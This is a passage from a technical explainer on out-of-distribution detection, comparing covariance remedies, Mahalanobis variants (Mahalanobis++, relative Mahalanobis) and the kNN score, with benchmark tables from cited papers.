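When some λ_j is close to zero, a tiny displacement along that direction can outweigh all the others. If λ_j is exactly zero, the matrix is singular and has no inverse. This always happens when there are fewer training examples than features, or when a feature is constant over the training set. Rounding can also make the matrix singular. According to a comment in the code library Fortuna, a matrix that is invertible in 64-bit arithmetic may be singular in 32-bit, so it is sensible to fit in 64-bit.

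Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how a poor covariance estimate affects detection. They trained a language model with 768 features to recognise users' requests from five examples per class, 60 in total. AUROC was 85.0% when they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples, and 98.9% when they estimated it from about 30,000 examples without training the network further. The features already separated familiar from unfamiliar requests, but the poor covariance estimate obscured that separation.

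There are four common remedies:

| Remedy | Weight on a direction with no training variance | What someone must set |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | None | A cut-off for "zero", usually left at the library's default |
| Constant ε added to the diagonal | 1/ε, which is huge if ε is tiny | ε |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | Moderate | Nothing |
| Dropping low-variance directions | None | The share of variance to keep |

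The pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the rest at zero. *Igeood* (2022) describes it as the usual choice for Lee and colleagues' method, whose covariance is often singular. Its drawback is that an OOD image may get no extra distance for activating a feature that no training image activated.

Adding a small constant to the diagonal instead gives such an activation enormous weight. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) added 10⁻⁵ to the shared covariance of features from brain recordings. The effect depends on the constant's size relative to the variances, and *COMBOOD* (2026) points out that a large enough constant turns the score into ordinary Euclidean distance. The pytorch-ood code (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*) adds 10⁻⁶ to the sum of the products in step 3, without dividing by N. For 50,000 training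 images, that is equivalent to adding only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the covariance. Skipping the division also rescales every score, which leaves the ranking almost unchanged but makes thresholds from other implementations unusable.

Shrinkage blends the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I

Here tr Σ / d is the average variance per direction. Small eigenvalues move up towards this average and large ones move down. The Ledoit–Wolf formula computes α from the training features by minimising the expected squared error of the estimate, so α needs no tuning. In the five-example test, Talur and colleagues found that the formula raised AUROC from 85.1% with the pseudo-inverse to 94.3%, slightly above the energy score's 93.9%. On another dataset, with 1,500 examples for the same 768 features, it made almost no difference (96.0% against 96.1%).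 *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses the same formula in a system that locates objects in images.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and keep either 95% or 99% of the total variance, chosen by a fixed rule on the eigenvalues. They tested three large pretrained image models without retraining them for the task. AUROC rose by about five to eight points over the plain score on ImageNet's far-OOD sets, but changed by less than one point either way on CIFAR. This is consistent with Kamoi and Kobayashi's findings. Their top nine directions held only about 70% of the variance, so a cut at 95% or 99% would keep many of the directions beyond those nine. A much harsher cut could discard the signal.

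Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is the safest default of the four when no OOD examples are available, because it needs only ID data and has little effect when that data is plentiful.

### The 2018 system and its tuning

Lee and colleagues' full system makes two additions to the plain score, and each needs extra settings.

The first addition changes the image before scoring it. The system computes how the score responds to each pixel value and shifts every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

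x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ S(x))

It then scores x̂ instead of x. This helps if the shift raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. Lee and colleagues chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. The step requires a backward pass and extra forward computation.

The second addition uses earlier layers. At the end of each main block of the network, the method averages each channel over all image positions, which gives one feature vector per block. It fits separate class means and a separate covariance for each block, then combines the blocks' scores in a weighted sum, α₁S₁ + … + α_L S_L. The weights come from a logistic regression trained to separate ID from OOD images.

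As noted earlier, Lee and colleagues tuned these settings on images from the OOD dataset under test. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD, they reported the contribution of each part:

| Detector | SVHN images rejected when 95% of CIFAR-10 images are accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| With input perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
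| With layer combination | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| With both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The plain score beat MSP by 22 points, and neither needed tuning. But it still accepted 45% of the house numbers, while either addition alone cut that to less than 9%. Lee and colleagues also ran ODIN, an earlier method that applies a temperature and a similar perturbation to the softmax probabilities. ODIN, which was also tuned on OOD images, rejected 86.55% of the house numbers, more than the plain score but less than the full Mahalanobis system.

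One reviewer objected that if the OOD data is known in advance, "then it's just a typical toy problem of two class classification". Zhang and colleagues later listed the paper among those that set hyperparameters using test samples.

#### Tuning on adversarial images instead

Because OOD images may not be available, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial images. The effect varied widely between datasets. For the ResNet, the share of OOD images rejected at the 95% setting was:

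| ID dataset | OOD dataset | MSP | Full system, tuned on OOD images | Full system, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 44.7% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 20.4% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

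The drop was small on two of the CIFAR-10 pairs and large on all three CIFAR-100 pairs. It also depended on the network. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the system rejected 91.4% of LSUN images under either kind of tuning, but adversarial tuning lowered its rejection rate on SVHN from 82.5% to 62.2%. Even in its worst result, the adversarially tuned system rejected about twice as many OOD images as MSP, so the additions do not work only by fitting the test's OOD dataset. However, they require generating adversarial images and training the regression.

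Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the full system on OOD datasets other than the one used to tune it. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on SVHN gave an AUROC of 43.4% on LSUN, which is worse than guessing, compared with 98.2% when they tuned on LSUN itself. For CIFAR-10, the same change lowered AUROC less, from 99.7% to 86.1%. A ResNet trained on SVHN and tuned with CIFAR-10 as OOD lost almost nothing. Tuning on whatever OOD images are available could therefore produce either an excellent detector or a useless one.

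The method became famous for rejecting more than 90% of OOD images on nearly every pair of datasets, but those results came from the tuned system. Without tuning, the score rejects 54.5% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the 53.8% that Maciejewski and colleagues measured on a different ResNet.

Results labelled "Mahalanobis" can come from different versions of the score. Müller and Hein observe that researchers have since moved to using only the features just before the logits, and call this plain score "hyperparameter-free". *MahaVar* (2026) defines the detector the same way. But in an earlier version of pytorch-ood, the Mahalanobis class perturbed its input by default, with ε = 0.002. The current version moves the perturbation to a separate class, MahalanobisODIN, so the Mahalanobis class can give different results depending on the installed version.

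## Why Mahalanobis fails on some classifiers, and two repairs

The plain Mahalanobis score works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others, and a classifier's accuracy does not predict which. Müller and Hein compared two transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, and a ViT-B trained with the "augreg" recipe classified 84.5%. Yet on NINCO, the plain score had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and only 31.3% with the less accurate ViT-B.

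The score can also fail on images that should be easy to reject. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tests detectors on 17 sets of 400 synthetic images each, including solid black, white and grey ones, which a covered lens or a broken camera could easily produce. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the usual 95% threshold. With a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. The plain score failed several of the 17 sets on at least 21 of 26 models.

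### Feature lengths that vary too much

Müller and Hein trace both problems to the length of the feature vector, ‖f‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the features of a class really followed a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared length would have

average = tr Σ + ‖μ‖²

variance = 2 · sum of λ_j² + 4 · sum of λ_j μ_j²

where λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal direction and μ_j is the mean's component along it. Müller and Hein combine these two formulas with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its average. They conclude that nearly all feature vectors in a class should have about the same length.

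This happens because the length combines many independent contributions, whose variations largely cancel. Take a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. In two dimensions, the squared length averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so lengths vary widely. In 1,024 dimensions, the number of features in SwinV2-B, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of only 45, so the length is about 32, give or take 2%. The effect is weaker if a few directions hold most of the variance, so we can't predict how a real network will behave from the formula alone.

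Müller and Hein therefore made three checks on real features:

- They drew random vectors from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the training features. For SwinV2-B the simulated lengths varied little, while the real ones varied widely within classes and between them.
- They subtracted the class means from the features and plotted the quantiles along several directions against those of a normal distribution. Gaussian features would give a straight line. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, had far too many extreme values.
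- They measured how much the variance of each class differs from the shared variance.

The average squared length of the vectors in a class is the squared length of their mean plus their total variance. The simulated vectors had the same class means as the real ones, so if average squared length differs more between the real classes than between the simulated ones, the real classes must spread by different amounts, which a shared covariance does not allow.

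The variance check turns this into a number. It first rescales the feature space so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. It then takes a random direction, subtracts 1 from the variance of one class along it, squares the result, and averages over directions and classes. For one class with covariance Σ_c, the average over directions has a closed form:

deviation = (2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²) / (d(d + 2)), with A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

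The deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. The square roots of these values show that a class variance typically differed from the shared value by about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg ViT. The augreg ViT was also close to Gaussian in the other two checks, which fits its good detection results.

### Why short features look familiar

If Σ is invertible, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a training image to its own class mean averages exactly d, the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. A typical familiar image is therefore far from its class mean, and the threshold has to be high enough to accept it. Images with unusually long feature vectors are even further away and raise the threshold more.

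An input with a short feature vector lies near the origin of the feature space. If the origin is within the threshold distance of a class mean, the detector accepts any input whose feature vector is short enough, regardless of what the picture shows.

Müller and Hein showed this on SwinV2-B by multiplying the features of NINCO images by a constant and leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. Doubling the NINCO features made the detector reject every NINCO image. Halving them made it accept every one, as did multiplying them by zero, which puts all the NINCO images at the origin.

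Black, grey and other nearly uniform images contain little for the network to respond to, so they tend to produce short features. This accounts for many of the failures on synthetic images. But short features are not a reliable sign of an OOD input. Across several models, NINCO photographs tended to have longer features than ImageNet photographs, so a detector that flagged only short features would miss many of them.

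### Mahalanobis++: discard the length

The repair is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before doing anything else:

1. Divide the features of each training image by their length: f̂ = f / ‖f‖.
2. Compute new class means and a new shared covariance from the scaled features.
3. For a new input, scale its features in the same way and compute the Mahalanobis score with the new means and covariance.

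Step 2 matters because means and covariances fitted to the original features describe a different space. The new class means will have length less than 1 and should not be rescaled to length 1. Any constant added to the diagonal of the covariance also needs rechecking, because one that was negligible for the original features may now dominate. The total variance of length-1 vectors is less than 1, so with 1,024 features the average variance per direction is below 0.001.

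Müller and Hein call the result Mahalanobis++. It adds no hyperparameters to tune, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also notes. The kNN score uses the same scaling.

For SwinV2-B, scaling lowered the variance deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 and FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The quantile plots also showed features closer to a normal distribution, though the fit was still imperfect. At the 95% threshold, the plain score wrongly flagged ImageNet images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and Mahalanobis++ wrongly flagged images from 728. If the errors fell at random on the 50,000 validation images, about 920 classes would have at least one. Some classes therefore still get more than their share of false alarms.

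The number of failed synthetic-image tests fell from 5 of 17 to none on ConvNeXtV2-B, from 10 to none on SwinV2-B, and from 14 to none on a ViT pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. These three results make Mahalanobis++ look somewhat better than it does across Müller and Hein's full list of 39 models, of which 35 failed at least one test with the plain score and 20 still did with Mahalanobis++. One ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K went from 16 failures to 15, and a DeiT3-B went from 14 to 15. Scaling removes feature length entirely, so short features cannot fully explain the failures of those two models.

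### When scaling does not help

Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR95 than the plain score on all but three, averaged over OpenOOD's five OOD sets:

| Model | Plain Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16, ImageNet-21k, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16, ImageNet-21k, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

The diagnosis explains the results for the two ViTs. Their feature lengths were already nearly constant and had no visible correlation with the score, so scaling had nothing to correct and only removed information. For the ViT-B16, the variance deviation was 0.05 before and after scaling.

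These models differ even when they share an architecture. Another ViT-B16, labelled "augreg2", started from the same kind of ImageNet-21k augreg checkpoint but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different image augmentations. Its feature lengths varied widely, and Mahalanobis++ reduced its FPR95 on NINCO from 69.8% to 45.9%. A user therefore can't choose the variant based on the architecture, or even the pretraining.

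With ResNet50, however, scaling improved FPR95 on the near-OOD sets from 75.5% to 65.4% but worsened it on the far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 43.0%. Feature length, or something else that scaling removes, apparently helped to identify images that were plainly different from the training data. Mahalanobis++ gives the feature vectors f and 10f the same score, so it will accept an input whose features have a familiar direction but an abnormal length.

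Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested a compromise that keeps part of the length:

f_β = f / ‖f‖^β

Setting β to 0 gives the plain score, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. On their 12 ImageNet transformers, full scaling improved detection for ten and raised FPR95 by about three points for each of the other two, both ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They chose β for each model from ID data alone, by tracking how it changes two properties of the features: the number of directions in which neighbouring points spread, and how quickly the within-class variance falls from one principal direction to the next. The chosen β undid nearly all the harm to the two ViTs. Averaged over the 12 models, FPR95 was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 37.2% for the plain score. That is a small gain for a search that needs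 a new fit for each of 17 values of β, and the selection rule is a heuristic. Tuning β makes most sense for someone whose model resembles those two ViTs and who does not want to choose between the variants by hand.

*MahaVar* aims to improve on Mahalanobis++ by using the pattern of distances to all the class means, on the grounds that the smallest distance alone omits useful information.

### Relative Mahalanobis: subtract what all classes share

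An earlier repair addresses a different weakness. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that most directions in feature space may carry no information about class. In-distribution and OOD inputs both vary along these directions, and the Mahalanobis distance adds up all that variation. When OOD images closely resemble the training images, the few directions in which they differ can add too little to the total for the score to detect them.

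Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels. It has the overall mean μ₀ and the covariance Σ₀ of the features around that mean. The relative Mahalanobis score is

S(x) = −min_c (D_c²(f) − D₀²(f))

where D_c² is the usual squared distance to class c and D₀² = (f − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (f − μ₀). The second distance is the same for every class, so the detector can compute it once and add it to the plain score. Nothing needs tuning.

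The subtraction amounts to a likelihood ratio. For Gaussians, log p(f | c) − log p₀(f) equals −½(D_c² − D₀²) plus a constant, so the relative score ranks inputs by how much more likely their features are under the best class's Gaussian than under the Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Ren and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on generative models, which compared a model of the content with a model of the background.

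Their simulation illustrates the problem with two classes of 1,024-dimensional points. The class means are −1 and +1 in the first dimension and identical in the other 1,023, and the standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension. The OOD points sit at −3 and +3 in the first dimension, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to their squared distance. But the other dimensions add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45, so two random points differ by about 64 by chance. The plain score had an AUROC of 83%. In the relative score, the contributions of the 1,023 shared dimensions cancel while about 55 of the OOD points' extra 64 remains, and AUROC was 100%.

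#### Two inputs at the same class distance

Suppose two inputs both have a squared distance of 30 to their nearest class mean. The plain score gives each of them −30. Their squared distances under the global Gaussian are 28 and 10:

| Input | Nearest class | Global | Plain score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28 | −30 | −2 |
| B | 30 | 10 | −30 | −20 |

With a threshold of, say, −8, the relative score accepts A and flags B. Input B is fairly ordinary for the training data as a whole but fits none of the classes, as an unfamiliar animal might if the training data were full of animals. Input A is almost as unusual for the whole dataset as it is for its nearest class, so the relative score discounts most of its distance as unrelated to class. Accepting A is right if it is a familiar object in odd lighting, but wrong if it is a page of text or a medical scan.

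#### Results on images, text and DNA

Ren and colleagues tested near-OOD pairs in three domains. For text they used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, in which the OOD requests match none of the known intents. For genomics, the classifier assigns DNA fragments of 250 letters to ten kinds of bacteria, and the OOD fragments come from 60 other kinds. In the table, BERT is a transformer for sequences such as text, and all figures are AUROC.

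| ID and OOD data | Network | Plain | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, trained from scratch | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomics | Convolutional, trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained only | 67.2% | 79.9% | n/a |
| CLINC | BERT, pretrained only | 75.5% | 92.0% | n/a |
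| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| CLINC | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Genomics | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

The largest gains are on networks that had never trained on the ID classes, and fine-tuning removes most of them except in genomics. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the features that carry no class information, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct. Janiak and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where the relative score helped most with networks not fine-tuned on it. The gains over MSP are much smaller than those over the plain score, with less than a point on the two WideResNet pairs and almost nothing for fine-tuned BERT on DNA.

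In the genomics experiments, the plain score also got worse as the classifier improved. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the convolutional network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off. Someone who stops training when accuracy peaks, as most people do, could therefore end up with a plain score that is barely better than chance.

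The relative score helps ImageNet classifiers more consistently on near-OOD images. In the NINCO results of Bitterwolf and colleagues, it had a lower FPR95 than the plain score on 24 of 26 models. The two exceptions were ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, for which the plain score already worked best. But the relative score, like the plain one, failed several synthetic-image tests on at least 21 of the 26 models, so subtracting a second distance does not solve the problem of short features.

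#### What the subtraction may discard

The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows this drawback. The class means there were (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the second feature had a variance of 0.25 and was unrelated to class. The global Gaussian has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 8 and 0.25. For the point (0, 100), the squared distance to the nearest class is 40,000 and the global one is 40,000.5, so the relative score is 0.5. The class mean (0, 0) also scores 0.5, so the relative score cannot distinguish the two points, even though their plain scores differ by 40,000.

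The same happens in any direction along which the class means do not differ, because Σ₀ is Σ plus the covariance of the class means. Once the feature space is rescaled so that the shared covariance has the same variance in every direction, the means of K classes differ in at most K − 1 directions, and the relative score depends only on those. For a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, it uses at most nine directions and ignores the other 503. The energy score has much the same limitation. With 1,000 ImageNet classes and 1,024 features, only about 25 directions drop out completely, though others may count for much less.

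Whether this matters depends on the OOD data. Ren and colleagues used the global Gaussian alone as a detector and got an AUROC of 52.9% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, barely better than guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that the same kind of detector worked well with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. Subtracting the global distance therefore loses little on the near pair but removes a strong signal on the far one. Müller and Hein's averages over 44 ImageNet models are consistent with this. The relative score lowered FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% on near-OOD sets but raised it from 29.1% to 30.5% on far-OOD sets.

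It is possible to combine the repairs by fitting both Gaussians to length-1 features. The four variants compare as follows on NINCO (FPR95):

| Model | Plain | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 58.2% | 31.3% | 48.2% | 34.4% |
| DeiT3-B16, ImageNet-21k | 52.5% | 38.8% | 47.4% | 38.3% |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 69.8% | 45.9% | 58.5% | 44.5% |
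| ResNet50 | 69.9% | 61.0% | 58.2% | 56.9% |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% | 35.2% | 37.1% |

On the first three models, scaling accounts for most of the improvement, and subtracting the global distance afterwards changes little. The subtraction helps more on ResNet50. Every repair makes detection worse on the augreg ViT.

### Checking a model before choosing

Most of this diagnosis needs only ID data, so anyone with the training features can repeat it in a few steps:

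1. Fit the plain score, and set its threshold to accept 95% of some ID images kept out of the fit.
2. For each class, draw random vectors from the Gaussian with that class's mean and the shared covariance. Compare the spread of their lengths with the spread of the real ones.
3. Compute the rank correlation between feature length and plain score on the held-out images. A strong negative value means that long features are lowering the score.
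4. Score a vector of zeros. If it passes the threshold, so will any input with short enough features.
5. Compute the variance deviation for the original and the length-1 features.

Step 5 can be done without a separate covariance matrix for each class by rescaling the centred training features with Σ^(−1/2), projecting them onto a hundred or so random unit vectors, and averaging the squared difference between each class's variance along each direction and 1. With n images per class, sampling noise adds roughly 2/n to this average. That is negligible for ImageNet, but with ten images per class it would be 0.2, too much for the measurement to be useful.

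If the real lengths vary much more than the simulated ones, or the zero vector passes, Mahalanobis++ is the better choice. The plain score is better if the lengths are nearly constant, the correlation is close to zero, and scaling leaves the deviation unchanged. Müller and Hein give no cut-off for the deviation. In their table, the deviation before scaling was 0.05 for the augreg ViT and between 0.12 and 0.26 for ten other models, all of which detected better after scaling. These are only eleven models, and ResNet50 is not among them, so a borderline result is weak evidence.

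None of these steps tests whether the relative score is justified. The case for it is strongest when the network has not been fine-tuned on the ID classes and the expected OOD inputs closely resemble those classes.

Solid black, white and grey images are also worth running through the finished detector. Because they are OOD examples, they should serve as a final test, not as a way to choose the variant. If the detector accepts them even after scaling, a separate rule can reject images with almost no variation between pixels before they reach the classifier.

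## The nearest-neighbour score: distance to stored examples

The Mahalanobis score, with or without scaling, summarises each class by a single mean. Suppose the "ship" images in CIFAR-10 formed two groups in feature space, sailing boats and container ships. The class mean would lie between them, perhaps where there are no training images, and an unfamiliar input that landed there would score as strongly in-distribution. The kNN score of Sun and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing an input with individual training examples instead of class means.

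Sun and colleagues also ran a test of multivariate normality on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian model. With enough images, such a test rejects normality even when the deviations are small, so the result alone does not show that a Gaussian detector will work badly.

### Storing the features and finding the neighbours

Setting up the detector takes one pass over the n training images, and scoring an input takes one search:

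1. Run each training image through the finished network and record its features f_i.
2. Divide the features by their length, z_i = f_i / ‖f_i‖, and store the result.
3. For a new input x, compute the features and divide them by their length in the same way to get z.
4. Compute the distance from z to every stored vector and find the k-th smallest, r_k(z).

The score is minus that distance:

S(x) = −r_k(z)

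The detector doesn't use the class labels, although the network that produced the features was trained on them. Sun and colleagues ran the search with Faiss, a library for fast nearest-neighbour search. Its Euclidean index returns squared distances, which rank inputs in the same order as the distances themselves but need a different threshold.

Because every vector has length 1, the distance between two of them depends only on the angle θ between them:

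‖z − z_i‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ) = 2 sin(θ/2)

The Euclidean distance between two feature vectors scaled to unit length increases with the angle between them. It is 0 when they point in the same direction, about 1.41 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. A search by cosine similarity therefore finds the same neighbours.

### An example on a circle

With two features, every length-1 vector is a point on a circle, so a single angle describes it. Suppose the detector has stored four training examples at 0, 5, 10 and 20 degrees, and k is 2.

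| Test input | Nearest stored example | Second nearest | Distance to second nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12° | 10° (2° away) | 5° (7° away) | 2 sin 3.5° = 0.122 | −0.122 |
| 60° | 20° (40° away) | 10° (50° away) | 2 sin 25° = 0.845 | −0.845 |

A threshold of, say, −0.3 accepts the first input and flags the second.

If the training set also contains a stray example at 62 degrees, perhaps a mislabelled photograph, then with k = 1 the distance for the input at 60 degrees falls to 0.035 and the detector accepts it. With k = 2, the second-nearest example is the one at 20 degrees, so the distance is 0.684 and the detector still flags the input. A larger k protects against more strays, but it also increases the distance for familiar inputs from any genuine group with fewer than k stored images. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000. They also tried the average distance to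 the k nearest examples, which worked about equally well.

### From distance to density

The k-th distance gives an estimate of how densely the training examples are packed around an input. By definition, k of the n stored examples lie within r_k, so that region holds roughly a fraction k/n of the training distribution. Dividing by the size of the region gives a density. With m features, the length-1 vectors form a surface of m − 1 dimensions, so the size of a small region grows as r_k to the power m − 1:

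p̂(z) = k / (n · c · r_k^(m−1))

where c is a constant. On the circle, half of the stored examples lie within 7 degrees of the input at 12 degrees, which is half the data in an arc of 14 degrees, or about 3.6% per degree. For the input at 60 degrees, the same half is spread over 100 degrees, or 0.5% per degree.

Since k, n and c are the same for every input, ranking inputs by −r_k gives the same order as ranking them by estimated density. The formula doesn't require the dense regions to be ellipsoids, or even connected, so the two groups of ships cause no difficulty.

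The density value itself is close to meaningless in a real network. With 512 features the exponent is 511, and a 1% difference in distance changes the estimate by a factor of about 160. A detector needs only the ranking, but the ranking also depends on how well the distances reflect the true density. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, proved that the average error shrinks at least as fast as

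(k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k

where d is the dimension. Their result assumes a density that changes gradually and stays above some positive minimum wherever there is data. For 50,000 training images, k = 50 and d = 511, the first term is 0.987, and halving it would take more images than anyone could ever collect. The guarantee is therefore empty for real networks, unless their features lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions. That is plausible, but the theory does not establish it.

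Zhao and Lai also show that the estimate is least accurate where the density is low. The k-th neighbour is far away there, so the estimate averages over a large region in which the density varies a lot. A detector has to set its threshold in such regions. The error does limited harm, because the distance still grows as an input moves away from all the training data, but the ranking of moderately unusual inputs is less certain.

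### What the theorem proves

Sun and colleagues give a theorem that connects the score to the best possible decision rule. Suppose a fraction ε of inputs is OOD. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input is ID:

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / ((1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z))

To use this, one needs the density of OOD inputs, which nobody knows. The theorem assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where the training density is low. There p_out equals a constant c₀, and everywhere else it is zero. In the low-density region, the probability reaches a required level β only if

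p_in(z) ≥ β ε c₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε))

In the theorem, the low-density region ends at exactly this value, so the best rule accepts inputs with a training density at or above it and rejects the rest. For example, if one input in ten is OOD and β is 0.5, the detector should accept an input when the training density there is at least a ninth of c₀. Replacing p_in with its kNN estimate turns this minimum density into a maximum r_k. With the right threshold, the kNN detector makes the same decisions as a Bayes classifier that uses the estimated densities.

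The step from estimated to true density relies on the convergence result above. The assumption that OOD inputs are spread evenly over feature space matters more. It makes ranking by training density the best possible rule, much as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' result for uniform noise, but real OOD inputs are rarely spread so evenly. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fox. Fox features will not be scattered evenly, and they probably lie between those of cats and dogs, close to both.

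Suppose the circle also has a second class, with stored examples at 40, 50, 55 and 60 degrees. An input at 30 degrees is 10 degrees from each of its two nearest neighbours, at 20 and 40 degrees, so its score is −0.174 and it passes the threshold of −0.3. The two neighbours belong to different classes, which might have suggested that the input is out-of-distribution, but the score ignores labels. A softmax score would probably be low here, because the input is halfway between the classes.

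### Why the features need length 1

Unless feature vectors are scaled to the same length, the distance between two of them depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. Suppose a stored vector has length 10. A familiar input has a feature vector of length 20 at 20 degrees from the stored one, and an unfamiliar input has a feature vector of length 5 at 60 degrees. The unfamiliar input is closer to the stored vector, at a distance of about 8.7 compared with 11.1 for the familiar input.

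| Input | Length | Angle | Distance before scaling | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 20° | 11.1 | 0.35 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 60° | 8.7 | 1.00 |

Before scaling, the unfamiliar input is closer to the stored example, even though it points in a very different direction. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in their ImageNet network, where ID images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images. Long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small, so the ID images ended up far from the stored examples.

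They ran the detector with and without scaling on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss (described below). Scaling lowered the average FPR95 by 61 points, to 38.5%. Without it, the detector accepted nearly every OOD image, so this step is the first thing to check if a kNN implementation gives terrible results.

However, the length gap is not universal. Müller and Hein found that NINCO photographs often have longer features than ImageNet photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on graph neural networks that predict numerical properties of materials, where feature length alone had an average AUROC of 50.0%, equal to chance. Scaling may still help in such a network by removing irrelevant variation, but there is no reason to expect a gain of 61 points.

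### The 2022 results with an ordinary classifier

Sun and colleagues tested the score on two kinds of network. For most readers, the relevant results are those for an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, they used an 18-layer ResNet and five OOD datasets. All figures are FPR95, in per cent, except those in the last row.

| OOD set | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
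| SVHN | 59.66 | 54.41 | 9.24 | 27.97 |
| LSUN, cropped | 45.21 | 10.19 | 67.73 | 18.50 |
| iSUN | 54.57 | 27.52 | 6.02 | 24.68 |
| Textures | 66.45 | 55.23 | 23.21 | 26.74 |
| Places365 | 62.46 | 42.77 | 83.50 | 47.84 |
| Average | 57.67 | 38.02 | 37.94 | 29.15 |
| Average AUROC | 90.86 | 93.05 | 86.50 | 94.55 |

The kNN score had the best average across the five sets, although it came second on every one. Energy and Mahalanobis each did very well on some sets and badly on others. Consistency matters more than a narrow win on one set when you cannot predict what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

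The Mahalanobis column lists an FPR95 of 9.24% on SVHN, which is far below the 45% that Lee and colleagues measured for their plain score and close to what they got after adding input perturbation or extra layers. The networks differ, but kNN may have been compared with an enhanced version of Mahalanobis here.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and four OOD sets, the picture is less favourable:

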